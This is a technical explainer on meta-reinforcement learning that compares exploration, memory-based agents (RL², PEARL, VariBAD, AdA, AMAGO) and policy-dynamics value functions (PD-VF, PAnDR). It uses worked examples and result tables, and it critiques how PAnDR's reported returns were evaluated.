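### Guessing a goal or sweeping the arc

A common shortcut is Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling. The agent draws one environment from its belief, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one episode, updates the belief and draws again. It only has to plan in ordinary MDPs.

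A small version of the semicircle problem shows how much reward the shortcut loses. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any of five neighbouring cells on an arc. The agent starts at the centre, four steps from each cell, and moving between neighbouring cells takes one step. An episode has ten steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 after each step that ends on the goal. If it knows where the goal is, it arrives on the fourth step and earns 7 in total.

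The sampling agent picks a cell, walks there and stays, because that is optimal if the guess is right. If the cell is empty, the agent rules it out and picks from the rest in the next episode. It is equally likely to succeed on any try from the first to the fifth, so it needs $(1+2+3+4+5)/5 = 3$ tries on average.

The planning agent walks to one end of the arc. It believes the goal is in that cell with probability 0.2, which is also its expected reward for stepping there. If the cell is empty, the probability for each of the other four rises to 0.25, and the next one is a single step away. The agent continues along the arc and finds the goal within the first episode, earning a reward between 3 and 7. From then on it goes straight to the goal.

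| Expected return in episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal known in advance | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 35 |
| Planning agent | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 33 |
| Sampling agent | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 7 | 21 |

The sampling agent never sweeps because sweeping is not optimal in any single environment. An agent that knew where the goal was would have no reason to visit the other cells.

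The size of the gap between the two agents depends on the family of environments. If episodes lasted only four steps, the planning agent could also check just one cell per episode and would lose its advantage. If the reward grew as the agent got closer to the goal, the first guess would usually reveal the goal, and the sampling agent would guess correctly from the second episode. The robot in the wind is a similar case, because almost any gait reveals the wind direction. Thompson sampling does badly when the informative actions are ones an agent would never take if it already knew the environment.

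Zintgraf and colleagues made the same comparison on a five-by-five grid, with 15-step episodes and a hidden goal that could be anywhere except near the start. From the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent performed as well as an agent that knew the goal, while posterior sampling needed six episodes to reach that level.

### RL²: memory that lasts for the whole trial

The most direct way to get a history-dependent policy is to give the agent a memory and train it with ordinary reinforcement learning. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) did this with a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector called its hidden state from one time step to the next. Hoppmann and Scholz call RL² the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners.

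At each step the network receives the current state, the previous action, the reward from that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode. From these and its hidden state it computes a new hidden state and the probabilities of the next action. The hidden state carries over when an episode ends and the environment resets. The agent clears it only when the trial ends and a new environment begins.

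The outer loop maximises the total discounted reward over the whole trial, so every episode counts. Different environments reward different behaviour, so the network can score well only if its hidden state carries information about which environment it is in. The inner loop updates this hidden state, and in a test environment it runs with the weights fixed. The name refers to these two levels, in which a slow reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the weights and the trained network works as a fast one.

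Because this objective is the BAMDP's, a perfectly trained RL² agent would be Bayes-optimal. Duan and colleagues measured how close RL² comes to this on problems with strong hand-designed solutions. One was the multi-armed bandit, in which each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and the agent tries to maximize its total reward over a fixed number of pulls. They also used randomly generated MDPs with ten states, five actions and ten-step episodes. They gave the true prior to the Bayesian algorithms they compared with RL².

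| Problem | Thompson sampling | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random MDPs, 10 episodes | 138.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random MDPs, 100 episodes | 1,939.5 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

With 50 arms and 100 pulls, Thompson sampling uses too many pulls on arms whose rewards are still uncertain, while RL² settles on a good arm in time. RL² is strongest on short trials and falls behind on long ones. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network by supervised learning to imitate the Gittins index, the best method with 500 pulls. The network then performed as well as the Gittins index, so it could represent a better strategy that the outer loop had failed to find.

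Later work also found RL² sensitive to the choice of outer-loop algorithm. In *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) reran RL² with PPO, a newer policy-gradient algorithm, and got much better results on locomotion benchmarks than earlier papers had reported.

### PEARL: guesses from a learned distribution

Duan and colleagues trained RL² on-policy, so every weight update needs new trials. Rakelly and colleagues designed PEARL to reuse old data during meta-training. It splits the agent into an encoder, which maps context to a distribution over an environment embedding $z$, and a policy $\pi(a|s,z)$, which treats a sample of $z$ as part of the state.

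The encoder looks at each transition separately. For transition $n$ it outputs a Gaussian with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$, and the distribution for the whole context is the product of these Gaussians. For each component of $z$,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_n \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_n \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

More precise transitions get more weight, and combining four equally informative ones gives half the standard deviation of one alone. The order of the transitions makes no difference. Rakelly and colleagues justify this by the Markov property, arguing that if the agent sees the full state, a set of transitions identifies the environment as well as a sequence does. Replacing the encoder with a recurrent network gave similar returns but slower training.

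In a new environment, PEARL does Thompson sampling:

1. Draw $z$ from a standard Gaussian, which serves as the prior.
2. Follow $\pi(a|s,z)$ for a whole episode with this $z$.
3. Add the transitions to the context, recompute the distribution, draw a new $z$ and return to the second step.

Meta-training uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates $Q(s,a,z)$. The critic's error also trains the encoder, together with a penalty on the distance between the encoder's distribution and the prior. The penalty discourages the encoder from storing details of the training environments that don't help the critic. Rakelly and colleagues found that training the encoder on the critic's error worked better than training it to predict states and rewards. Using the critic's error has a clear advantage when environments differ in irrelevant ways,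 since the agent only needs to identify the differences that change what it should do.

The actor and critic learn from the entire buffer of past transitions, but the encoder's context comes only from recently collected data. At test time the agent will gather context with its current policy, and transitions from a much older policy look different. When Rakelly and colleagues drew the context from the whole buffer, performance fell significantly. The problem is worse in purely offline training, which has no recently collected data.

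On six families of locomotion environments, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer meta-training samples than MAML, ProMP and RL², and its final returns were 50 to 100% higher in five of the six. Returns were measured in the episode after two episodes of context and averaged over three runs. Two of the families contain only a forward and a backward environment. Three others had 100 training and 30 test environments, and the sixth, a walker with varying physical parameters, had 40 and 10.

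The semicircle task, with reward only near the goal, tests exploration more directly. PEARL trained on 100 goals and was tested on 100 new ones, where it began to adapt after about five episodes on average. That is faster than earlier methods but slower than sweeping the semicircle. A version that replaced the distribution over $z$ with a single estimate failed because, without sampled guesses, only its individual actions were random. Rakelly and colleagues also made meta-training easier by using a reward that increased steadily towards the goal.

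### VariBAD: the whole belief as an input

PEARL gives its policy one sample from the inferred distribution over environments, which doesn't indicate how uncertain the inference is. VariBAD gives its policy the full distribution, so the policy can learn to explore while uncertainty is high and exploit once it is low.

A recurrent encoder maps the history $h_t$ to a Gaussian $q(m \mid h_t)$ over an environment embedding $m$. The policy takes the current state and the mean and standard deviation of this Gaussian, which stand in for the belief in the BAMDP.

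To make the Gaussian informative, Zintgraf and colleagues add a decoder, a network that predicts next states and rewards from the current state, the action and a sample of $m$. At every time step $t$, the encoder and decoder maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q(m|h_t)}\left[\log p(h_{\text{end}} \mid m)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(m \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(m \mid h_{t-1})\right),$$

where $h_{\text{end}}$ is the history of the complete trial, given its actions. The first term rewards good predictions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it keeps each new belief close to the last unless the evidence justifies a change. The two terms together form a lower bound on the log-probability of the trial.

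The decoder has to predict the trial both before and after time $t$. If it reconstructed only the past, the encoder would only need to store what happened, but predicting the future also requires information about places the agent has not visited yet. If the agent has found two cells of the arc empty, the best prediction gives each of the other three a one-in-three chance.

The policy trains with an on-policy algorithm on the most recent data, while the encoder and decoder train on a larger buffer. Zintgraf and colleagues found it unnecessary to pass the policy's gradients into the encoder, and leaving them out made training faster. At test time the agent runs only the encoder and the policy. Removing the decoder and its loss from training would make the method similar to RL². Dorfman and colleagues later replaced the on-policy algorithm with an off-policy one, which greatly reduced the data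 VariBAD needs in online training and made possible their offline method, BOReL.

From the third episode on, VariBAD's average performance over 20 runs on the five-by-five grid matched that of an agent given the goal. The decoder also made the belief visible, as its predicted chance of reward dropped to zero for each cell the agent had visited. The variance of $m$ fell sharply when the agent found the goal.

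Zintgraf and colleagues then compared first-episode returns on four locomotion families over five runs. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, and VariBAD came close to a policy that received the true description of the environment. RL² did worse than VariBAD when the cheetah's direction varied, and it trained less stably. PEARL performed well only from the third episode, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to it because it does not aim for a high return in its first episode. Two of the four families again contain only two tasks, running forward and running backward, so the families that vary the cheetah's target speed or randomize the walker's physical parameters are better evidence.

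| | RL² | PEARL | VariBAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What stores the history | Hidden state of a recurrent network | Product of one Gaussian per transition | Gaussian from a recurrent network |
| What trains the memory | Return | Critic's error | Prediction of the whole trial |
| What the policy receives | The hidden state | One sample per episode | Mean and spread at every step |
| Exploration | Learned | Thompson sampling | Learned |
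| Original meta-training | On-policy | Off-policy | On-policy |

### Larger memories

A recurrent network must select what to store before it is clear what will be needed later. A Transformer can instead use attention to look up any earlier step still in its context window. Training Transformers with reinforcement learning was often unstable at first, but from 2023 on, researchers got it to work in much larger families of environments.

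In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world. Each environment has its own layout, goal and rules for how objects combine. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube may replace both with other objects. The agent sees pixels and is told the goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden. It gets reward only while the goal is satisfied. Its inner loop follows RL², with memory that lasts through one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds each.

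The single-player agent had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in the Transformer, and trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion environments. Most random environments are too easy or too hard to learn from, so an automatic curriculum picked ones near the limit of the agent's ability. For the first four billion steps, the agent also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller, already trained teacher.

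The team tested AdA on 1,000 new environments from the training distribution. In over 80% of them, its score in the last episode rose with the number of episodes, and it continued to improve up to 13 episodes, more than twice as many as in any training trial. With one episode, it did as well as an agent trained only on single episodes, so learning to adapt had not lowered its initial performance. On 30 more environments, which the team designed by hand, AdA and human players improved at similar rates. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rates of improvement are a better comparison than the scores themselves.

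Several ablations indicate why this worked. A recurrent network of the same total size did not adapt in these environments, but adding attention to it recovered most of the Transformer's performance. Both curricula the team tried far outperformed uniform sampling. Increasing the pool from 200 million to 25 billion environments raised test scores, especially for the larger of two models. Lengthening the memory also helped, even when it was already longer than the trial.

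*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) made long memories practical with an open-source, off-policy method. It trains one Transformer for both the actor and the critic, on whole trials at once, whereas earlier off-policy agents usually had a separate memory network for each. It also uses a discount factor of at least 0.999, where most earlier methods had to stay at or below 0.99 to remain stable. At 0.999, a reward 200 steps away keeps 82% of its value. At 0.99 it keeps only 13%, so an agent has little reason to spend one episode exploring to prepare for the next.

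On POPGym, a set of 39 memory problems, AMAGO averaged 0.95 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores of the earlier methods. On the nine problems that depend most on recall, it reached 0.999, while the best earlier recurrent agent scored 0.19. In a maze where the last action depends on the very first observation, it remained optimal at 10,000 steps, the longest sequence that fit in the graphics processor's memory. But recall is only one part of adaptation. On a sample of robot-arm families from the Meta-World benchmark, longer contexts barely changed success in training and slightly lowered it in test environments. Grigsby and colleagues suspect overfitting, since these families are small and a short context is enough to infer the goal.

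Attention also requires much more computation over many episodes. The network compares each step with every earlier one, so a trial ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much. *METTA* (2026) avoids this by separating adaptation within an episode from a neural memory that collects evidence across episodes.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies multi-episode training to a language model. In environments it had not trained on, the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and outperformed models fine-tuned with ordinary reinforcement learning.

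*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* combines a Transformer agent with a policy that learns behaviours without rewards. The combined method, MetaBFM, models the reward as $\phi(s)^\top z$, where $\phi(s)$ are learned features of the state and $z$ is a vector that the second policy takes as input. In a new environment, the agent can fit $z$ to the rewards it has seen so far by linear regression. MetaBFM was trained on 10,000 variations of a simulated walker, with a reward only for walking forward. When it acted like a standard meta-RL agent, it performed about as well as one on unseen walkers. When it used the fitted $z$, it also learned new rewards that the standard agent failed to follow, such as one for walking backward.

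### A fast learner for one family

When a new environment belongs to the training family, these methods need less experience to adapt than gradient steps do. In Beck and colleagues' example of a kitchen robot, a policy-gradient learner may have to touch a hot stove several times before its gradient estimate is good enough to make it stop, while an agent with memory can change its behaviour after one touch. If training has gone well, the agent with memory also explores in the way that earns the most reward for that family and number of episodes.

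Most of the interaction happens during meta-training. Even if each of AdA's 100 billion steps were a single frame at 30 frames per second, they would take more than a century of continuous play. That is possible in a simulator but not on a physical robot. PEARL needs fewer steps, but it still requires live interaction.

Outside the family, the agent is not guaranteed to improve at all. Suppose the goal on the arc lies in a sixth cell, just past the end. The prior gives that cell a probability of zero, and no observation can raise it because Bayes' rule only multiplies probabilities. Finding the other five cells empty rules out every environment to which the prior gave any probability, so the exact belief is undefined. A trained encoder will still output some vector, but training did not determine what it should be. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that in such cases the inference will go wrong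 and, separately, the policy will be unable to interpret the unfamiliar belief. VariBAD's poor scores with fixed weights in the tests by Xiong and colleagues fit this expectation.

AdA's developers responded to this limit by making the family of training environments enormous, so a new environment is less likely to fall outside it. AdA still did not solve one hand-designed environment that human players solved by using one object as a tool to move another. The developers note that such situations are extremely rare in AdA's training world.

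An agent could at least try to detect that its environment is outside the family it was trained on. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest keeping VariBAD's decoder at test time and comparing its predictions with what happens. Large errors would be a sign that the agent's belief about the environment is unreliable and that the agent needs further training.

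## Valuing policies and environments together

PEARL and VariBAD each train a single policy that takes in what the agent has inferred about its environment, so the policy learns one way of behaving for each environment. The alternative is to keep many ways of behaving, good and bad, learn how much reward each would get in each environment, and search among them when the agent meets a new environment. Raileanu and colleagues introduced this approach as PD-VF (policy-dynamics value function), and Sang and colleagues adapted it to recorded data in PAnDR (Policy Adaptation with Decoupled Representations).

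### Returns for every pairing

Raileanu and colleagues trained one policy in each of Ant-wind's twenty winds and then ran it in all of them. These are the average returns of three of the policies in three of the winds:

| | Wind 1 | Wind 11 | Wind 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy 5 | 935 | −264 | 248 |
| Policy 12 | 266 | 235 | 151 |
| Policy 15 | 420 | −5 | 654 |

Each of the three policies is the best of all twenty in one of these winds. Policy 12 looks mediocre in wind 1 but is the best in wind 11, which blows the opposite way.

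An ordinary value function $V^\pi(s)$ covers one policy in one wind, which is one cell of this table. A policy conditioned on an environment embedding covers every wind, but it has only one behaviour for each. A policy-dynamics value function covers the whole table, including winds and policies that training never paired:

$$W(s,\pi,d) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid s_0 = s,\; a_t \sim \pi,\; s_{t+1} \sim P_d\,\right].$$

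$W(s,\pi,d)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$ in the environment with hidden parameter $d$. If $W$ is accurate and the agent has worked out $d$, it can adapt by finding the $\pi$ with the highest $W(s_0,\pi,d)$, which takes computation but no further interaction with the environment. In principle, the search can also find a policy better than any in the training set.

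### Four phases

A network can't take a wind or a policy as input directly, so PD-VF first turns both into vectors. For Ant-wind it works like this:

1. PPO trains five policies with different random seeds in each of the fifteen training winds. Each of these 75 policies gets 3 million time steps, 225 million in all. Every policy then runs in every training wind, including those it has never practised in.
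2. Two pairs of encoders and decoders learn the embeddings. The environment encoder maps the first few transitions $(s,a,s')$ of an episode to a vector $z_d$, and its decoder predicts $s'$ from $s$, $a$ and $z_d$. The policy encoder maps the state–action pairs of a full episode to a vector $z_\pi$, and its decoder predicts $a$ from $s$ and $z_\pi$.
3. A further network learns $W$ by supervised regression. Its inputs are the initial state and the two embeddings, and its target is the return of the episode.
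4. In a test wind, one of the trained policies acts for a few steps. The environment encoder computes $z_d$ from them, the agent finds the $z_\pi$ that maximises $W$, and the policy decoder chooses the actions for the rest of the episode.

The environment decoder receives no history, so it can predict well only if $z_d$ contains information about the wind. The policy decoder becomes a policy once $z_\pi$ is fixed. Both encoders are Transformers that ignore the order of their inputs and produce unit vectors, which have eight components in Ant-wind.

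At test time no weights change, and the agent doesn't need to observe any rewards. It makes its choice only once per episode, so $W$ has to be accurate only for initial states.

### A quadratic score

Raileanu and colleagues gave $W$ a form that makes the search for the best policy embedding trivial:

$$W(s_0, z_\pi, z_d) = z_\pi^\top A\, z_\pi, \qquad A = LL^\top,$$

where a network computes the lower-triangular matrix $L$ from $s_0$ and $z_d$. Take a case with two components and

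$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Any vector of length 1 is $z = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ for some angle $\theta$, and its score is

$$z^\top A z = 2\cos^2\theta + 2\cos\theta\sin\theta + 2\sin^2\theta = 2 + \sin 2\theta.$$

The score is highest, at 3, when $z$ is at 45 degrees, so $z = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. It is lowest, at 1, when $z = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. In general, the best unit vector is the eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is its score. A standard matrix routine finds both without a step-by-step search.

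The convenience has two costs. The first is that the signs cancel:

$$(-z)^\top A(-z) = z^\top A z,$$

so $(-1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ also scores 3. The policy decoder, however, treats $z$ and $-z$ as different inputs and will usually turn them into different behaviour. If one of them really earns 3 and the other 1, the best that a least-squares fit can do is predict 2 for both. The matrix routine then returns one of the two, and $W$ offers no basis for preferring it. Raileanu and colleagues describe no rule for choosing the sign.

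The other drawback is that $W$ can't be negative, because $z^\top LL^\top z$ is the squared length of $L^\top z$. In Ant-wind, 65 of the 300 average returns that the twenty policies earned in the fifteen training winds are negative, and the lowest is −336. The closest prediction $W$ can make for these is zero. The regression still has to fit them, even though an agent looking for the best policy doesn't need to rank the worst ones, and the errors may distort the scores of better policies.

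This second limit is easy to remove. Raileanu and colleagues state that $A$ must be positive-definite, but the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue maximises the score for any symmetric matrix, so this requirement can be dropped. Adding a constant to all returns would also work. Neither change would solve the problem with the sign.

### Returning to the training winds

When fitted only to the original 75 policies, $W$ may be inaccurate at the embedding that maximises it, which may lie far from all of theirs. PD-VF therefore collects more data in a second training stage. In each of up to twenty rounds, it computes the best embedding according to the current $W$, runs the decoded policy in the training environments, adds the result to the dataset and fits $W$ again. It retrains the policy decoder in a similar way, adding the states that the newly selected policies visit.

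Raileanu and colleagues tested PD-VF without each of these procedures and found that the full version performed better overall. Both procedures need live interaction with the training environments, so a learner with only logged data would have to stop after the first fit.

### The original tests

The other three environment families are Spaceship, Swimmer and Ant-legs. In Spaceship, a charged ship has to leave a room through a door while two fixed charges push and pull it. In Swimmer, a three-link robot swims forward in a current. Like Ant-wind, both have fifteen training environments and five adjacent held-out ones, arranged around a circle. In Ant-legs, the four-legged robot's ankle lengths vary in training, and its leg lengths also vary in the four test environments. The agent has one step to infer the environment in Spaceship and Swimmer, two in Ant-wind and four in Ant-legs.

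Over five seeds, PD-VF outperformed MAML, RL² and a single PPO policy in most test environments. The comparison with MAML means little. Raileanu and colleagues allowed MAML one gradient step on a trajectory as short as the one PD-VF used for inference, and describe this as an advantage for MAML because PD-VF doesn't update any weights. But Finn and colleagues gave MAML 20 or more full episodes per gradient step, and a policy gradient estimated from one or two time steps is almost pure noise. In Spaceship, the ship receives its only reward at the end of the episode, so after one step there is usually no reward from which to estimate a gradient.

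RL² is a fairer comparison because its recurrent network can adapt after every step. Three other comparisons are more useful still because they use PD-VF's environment embedding without its value function. One trains a single policy that takes the embedding as input. Another uses the policy from the training environment with the closest embedding. The third clusters the training environments and trains one policy per cluster. PD-VF outperformed all three overall, which is the best evidence that estimating the value of many policies helps beyond identifying the environment.

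Raileanu and colleagues also trained PPO directly in each test environment and call its return an upper bound, but their table of returns shows that other policies can exceed it. In wind 20, the policy trained there averages 392, while policy 5, which never trained in that wind, averages 634. PPO often settles on a poor gait, so a method that can choose among many gaits may beat a policy trained in the test environment.

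Swimmer hardly requires adaptation. Of the twenty policies, number 8 is the best in 18 of the 20 currents, including all five test currents, and is close to the best in the other two. Changing the current mostly raises or lowers every policy's return together, so a method can do well by finding one good policy and using it in every current.

### PAnDR

Sang and colleagues kept PD-VF's overall plan but dropped the extra interaction, so everything before the test environment uses a fixed dataset. For Ant-wind, the data come from fifteen policies, one trained in each training wind. Each policy ran for 50 episodes in each wind, for a total of 11,250 episodes (15 × 15 × 50). Running every policy in every wind, which other work calls policy replaying, produces a much tidier dataset than most real logs.

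PAnDR changes how the environment encoder learns. PD-VF trained it to help predict the next state. PAnDR uses contrastive learning, which pulls together the embeddings of contexts from the same environment and pushes apart those from different ones. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(z^\top B z^+)}{\exp(z^\top B z^+) + \sum_{j}\exp(z^\top B z^-_j)}\right],$$

where $z$ and $z^+$ are embeddings of two contexts from one environment, the $z^-_j$ come from other environments, and $B$ is a learned matrix. Suppose there are three contexts from other environments. If the encoder gives all pairs the same score, the loss is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If it gives the matching pair a score of 2 and the others 0, the loss falls to 0.34. The matching contexts can come from different policies, so the encoder can't rely on a particular policy's habits to recognise the wind.

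Environment embeddings may still contain some information about the policy. A robot that has learned to push hard against a headwind will push hard in any wind, and the encoder's output could indicate a headwind because of the pushing. Raileanu and colleagues found something similar in Ant-wind, where the environment embeddings also contained policy information.

Sang and colleagues tried to separate the two by means of mutual information,

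$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right],$$

which is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent and grows as each reveals more about the other. They train the encoders to reduce $I(z_d; z_\pi)$. The exact quantity is out of reach, so an auxiliary network $q$ learns to predict $z_d$ from $z_\pi$, and the encoders reduce the estimate

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{same data}}\left[\log q(z_d \mid z_\pi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unrelated data}}\left[\log q(z_d \mid z_\pi)\right].$$

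If the policy embedding from the same episodes is no better for predicting $z_d$ than one picked at random, the estimate is zero.

On its own, this term has a useless solution in which both encoders output constants, which contain no information to share. To prevent this, PAnDR trains another encoder on the combination of policy and environment to produce a joint embedding $z_b$, and adds a second term that rewards the first two encoders when $z_d$ and $z_\pi$ together predict $z_b$.

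The last change is to replace the quadratic form with an ordinary neural network, which can represent negative returns and can give $z$ and $-z$ different values. The network has no closed-form maximum, so PAnDR climbs it by gradient ascent:

$$z_\pi \leftarrow z_\pi + \eta\,\nabla_{z_\pi} W(s_0, z_d, z_\pi).$$

In a test environment, the agent first collects 50 steps of context with one of the training policies and computes $z_d$. It then takes 100 steps of ascent by default, and the decoder turns the result into actions.

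Sang and colleagues tested PAnDR on Spaceship, Ant-wind, Swimmer and a version of the cheetah with varying joint damping, with eight training and five test environments. Over seven trials it outperformed PD-VF and MAML, though it beat MAML only slightly on Spaceship. In some test environments it also outperformed PPO trained there for 3 million steps. MAML had ten updates with 20 episodes each, a much more reasonable allowance than in the original PD-VF tests.

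This comparison used only the first stage of PD-VF. Sang and colleagues began with the complete published code, but over three seeds they couldn't reproduce the reported scores on Swimmer or Spaceship. The second stage also made training take about three times as long as PAnDR's, so they left it out. The comparison is therefore fair as one between offline methods, but it doesn't show that PAnDR beats the complete PD-VF.

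### Choosing the best embedding

Sang and colleagues describe the ascent as needing no interaction with the test environment. They also write that they used the "best-performing" embedding encountered along the way. According to the appendix, they found it by evaluating the updated policy after each step. This caused "heavy computational overhead", so they also tried evaluating less often.

The evaluations were almost certainly episodes in the test environment. Ascent already computes $W$ for each embedding, so ranking the candidates by $W$ would have required no extra computation. The appendix also plots the episode returns of the candidate policies during ascent.

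The appendix compares this selection with simply using the last embedding after 200 steps. Averaged over the five test environments, the returns are:

| | Last embedding | Best of 10 evaluated | Best of 200 evaluated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spaceship | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Ant-wind | 394 | 540 | 629 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 104 | 128 |
| Cheetah with varying damping | 180 | 470 | 723 |

Without selecting the best embedding, PAnDR fails on Spaceship and loses three quarters of its return on the cheetah. In one cheetah environment, the last embedding has an average return of −91, while the best has 804. Evaluating 200 candidate embeddings takes at least 200 episodes, so the stated budget of 50 steps is misleading. With the default of 100 ascent steps, the evaluation would still take at least 100 episodes.

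Picking the highest-scoring candidate also inflates its score. If all 200 candidates were equally good and each evaluation was one noisy episode, the best score would still be nearly three standard deviations above the true average. Running the winner again would remove this bias, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

It also affects two of the paper's other findings. Sang and colleagues report that returns rise steadily with the number of ascent steps, but the best result so far can never fall, even if later steps do worse. They also find that a neural $W$ with gradient ascent is better than the quadratic form. The quadratic form produces a single embedding, while ascent produces a hundred and keeps the one that did best in the test environment, so some or all of the advantage may come from the extra tries.

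The results on the embeddings are more trustworthy because the versions compared used the same optimization method. Replacing next-state prediction with contrastive learning improved PD-VF even when both versions used the quadratic form and had one try. Removing either mutual-information term lowered PAnDR's returns, and all of those variants used gradient ascent.

Neither paper reports results for the simplest alternative, which is to skip adaptation and use the existing policy that did best on average in the training environments. Based on the returns that Raileanu and colleagues published, this policy averages 0.85 in the five test environments of Spaceship, 551 in Ant-wind and 174 in Swimmer. That is better than PAnDR's last embedding in all three families, and in Swimmer it is also well above the best of 200. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their policies separately,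 and Sang and colleagues note that PPO had done poorly in several of their training environments, which lowered the quality of their data. Still, a fixed policy that does this well leaves little room for adaptation to improve returns, except in Ant-wind.

### What a few steps can reveal

PD-VF and PAnDR both depend on identifying the environment from a short context. This is plausible in the families they were built for, where almost any movement reveals the wind or current. Raileanu and colleagues plotted the environment embeddings and found that they followed the circle of true directions, with the held-out environments in the right places.

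An agent can detect other hidden parameters only in certain places. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, trained a similar encoder on mazes whose walls and doorways change from one environment to the next. The agent sees only its own coordinates, so it learns about a wall by failing to move through it. They varied the context from 50 to 200 steps. Performance was poor with contexts shorter than one 100-step episode, improved up to that length and then levelled off.

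In such a maze, PD-VF's one to four steps would reveal almost nothing. More steps would help only if they led somewhere informative, and neither PD-VF nor PAnDR learns how to explore. Both collect their context with a policy trained to earn reward in some other environment. PD-VF also selects its policy only once and does not use what the rest of the episode reveals, whereas VariBAD updates its belief at every step.

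### Accuracy at the maximum

The search also depends on $W$ being accurate for the policy it selects, which is harder than being accurate on average. Suppose ten policies all have a true expected return of 500, and $W$ estimates each with an independent error of standard deviation 50. The highest estimate will be about 577 on average, but the selected policy's expected return is still 500. This overestimate is harmless here because the policies are equally good. In a continuous embedding space, however, the errors are usually largest far from the training policies, and gradient ascent can move there because PAnDR's update has no term that keeps $z_\pi$ near embeddings from the data.

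This explains why PD-VF used the training environments again to test the policies it selected. It may also explain why PAnDR's last embeddings were poor. Sang and colleagues observed that ascent often improved a bad starting policy but could make a nearly optimal one worse.

Work on value functions for many policies in a single environment gives an idea of how much data an accurate $W$ might need. In *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) proposed giving the value function the policy's weights as an input. It can then retain what it has learned about earlier policies, which an ordinary value function loses as it is updated to match the current one. According to *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025), some methods of this kind improve the policy by following the gradient of the value function with respect to the policy input, much as PAnDR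 does. Others use the extra input only to improve value estimates and leave the policy update unchanged.

Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, followed that gradient on a simulated ant, without changing the environment. At each iteration they randomly perturbed the current policy's weights to get thousands of variants, ran them in parallel and fitted the value function to their returns. The method needed at least 2,048 variants per iteration to solve the task. With fewer, it struggled to reach a quarter of the maximum return, and with 4,096 it was competitive with PPO and soft actor-critic. They also had to keep every policy weight between −0.1 and 0.1 to make training stable.

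PD-VF uses 75 policies and PAnDR uses 15, and their value functions must also cover a range of environments. An eight-component embedding is a far smaller space to cover than thousands of weights, so the policy counts aren't directly comparable. But Bohlinger and Peters could also check each new policy immediately, which an offline learner can't do.

### From embedding to behaviour

Even if $W$ is perfect, the decoder still has to turn the chosen embedding into the behaviour whose value $W$ predicts. It learned to do this by copying the actions of the training policies, and nothing guarantees sensible behaviour for embeddings between those of the training policies. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, an embedding halfway between theirs may decode to the average of their actions, which leads straight into the obstacle.

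Copying errors can also compound, because a small error in one action takes the robot to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next error is likely to be larger. PD-VF addresses this by training the decoder further on newly visited states, but PAnDR has only the recorded states. Sang and colleagues acknowledge that decoding can produce invalid policies if a method ignores the decoder's uncertainty, and that researchers know little about the shape of the space that ascent moves through.

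A direct check would be to encode each training policy, decode it and compare the returns of the original and the copy. Neither paper reports this, so when PAnDR's last embedding does badly, readers cannot tell whether $W$ picked a bad policy or the decoder failed to reproduce a good one.

### Later policy spaces

More recent work also searches a space of policy embeddings but replaces the regression on returns. *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) needs no search to adapt to a new goal. It builds both the policy and the value function from a fixed set of learned components. A network computes weights from the goal, and the value of an action is the weighted sum of the value components. The policy uses the same weights, so adapting to a new goal takes one pass through the network.

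Behavioural foundation models learn a large family of policies $\pi_z$ from recorded transitions without rewards. One type, the forward-backward representation, estimates how much time each policy will spend in each state. Multiplying these times by the reward in each state and summing gives the policy's value, so the agent can choose a $z$ for a new reward without further training. Bobrin and colleagues showed that this method fails when the data come from several environments, because the model averages over their dynamics and the resulting policy may suit none of them.

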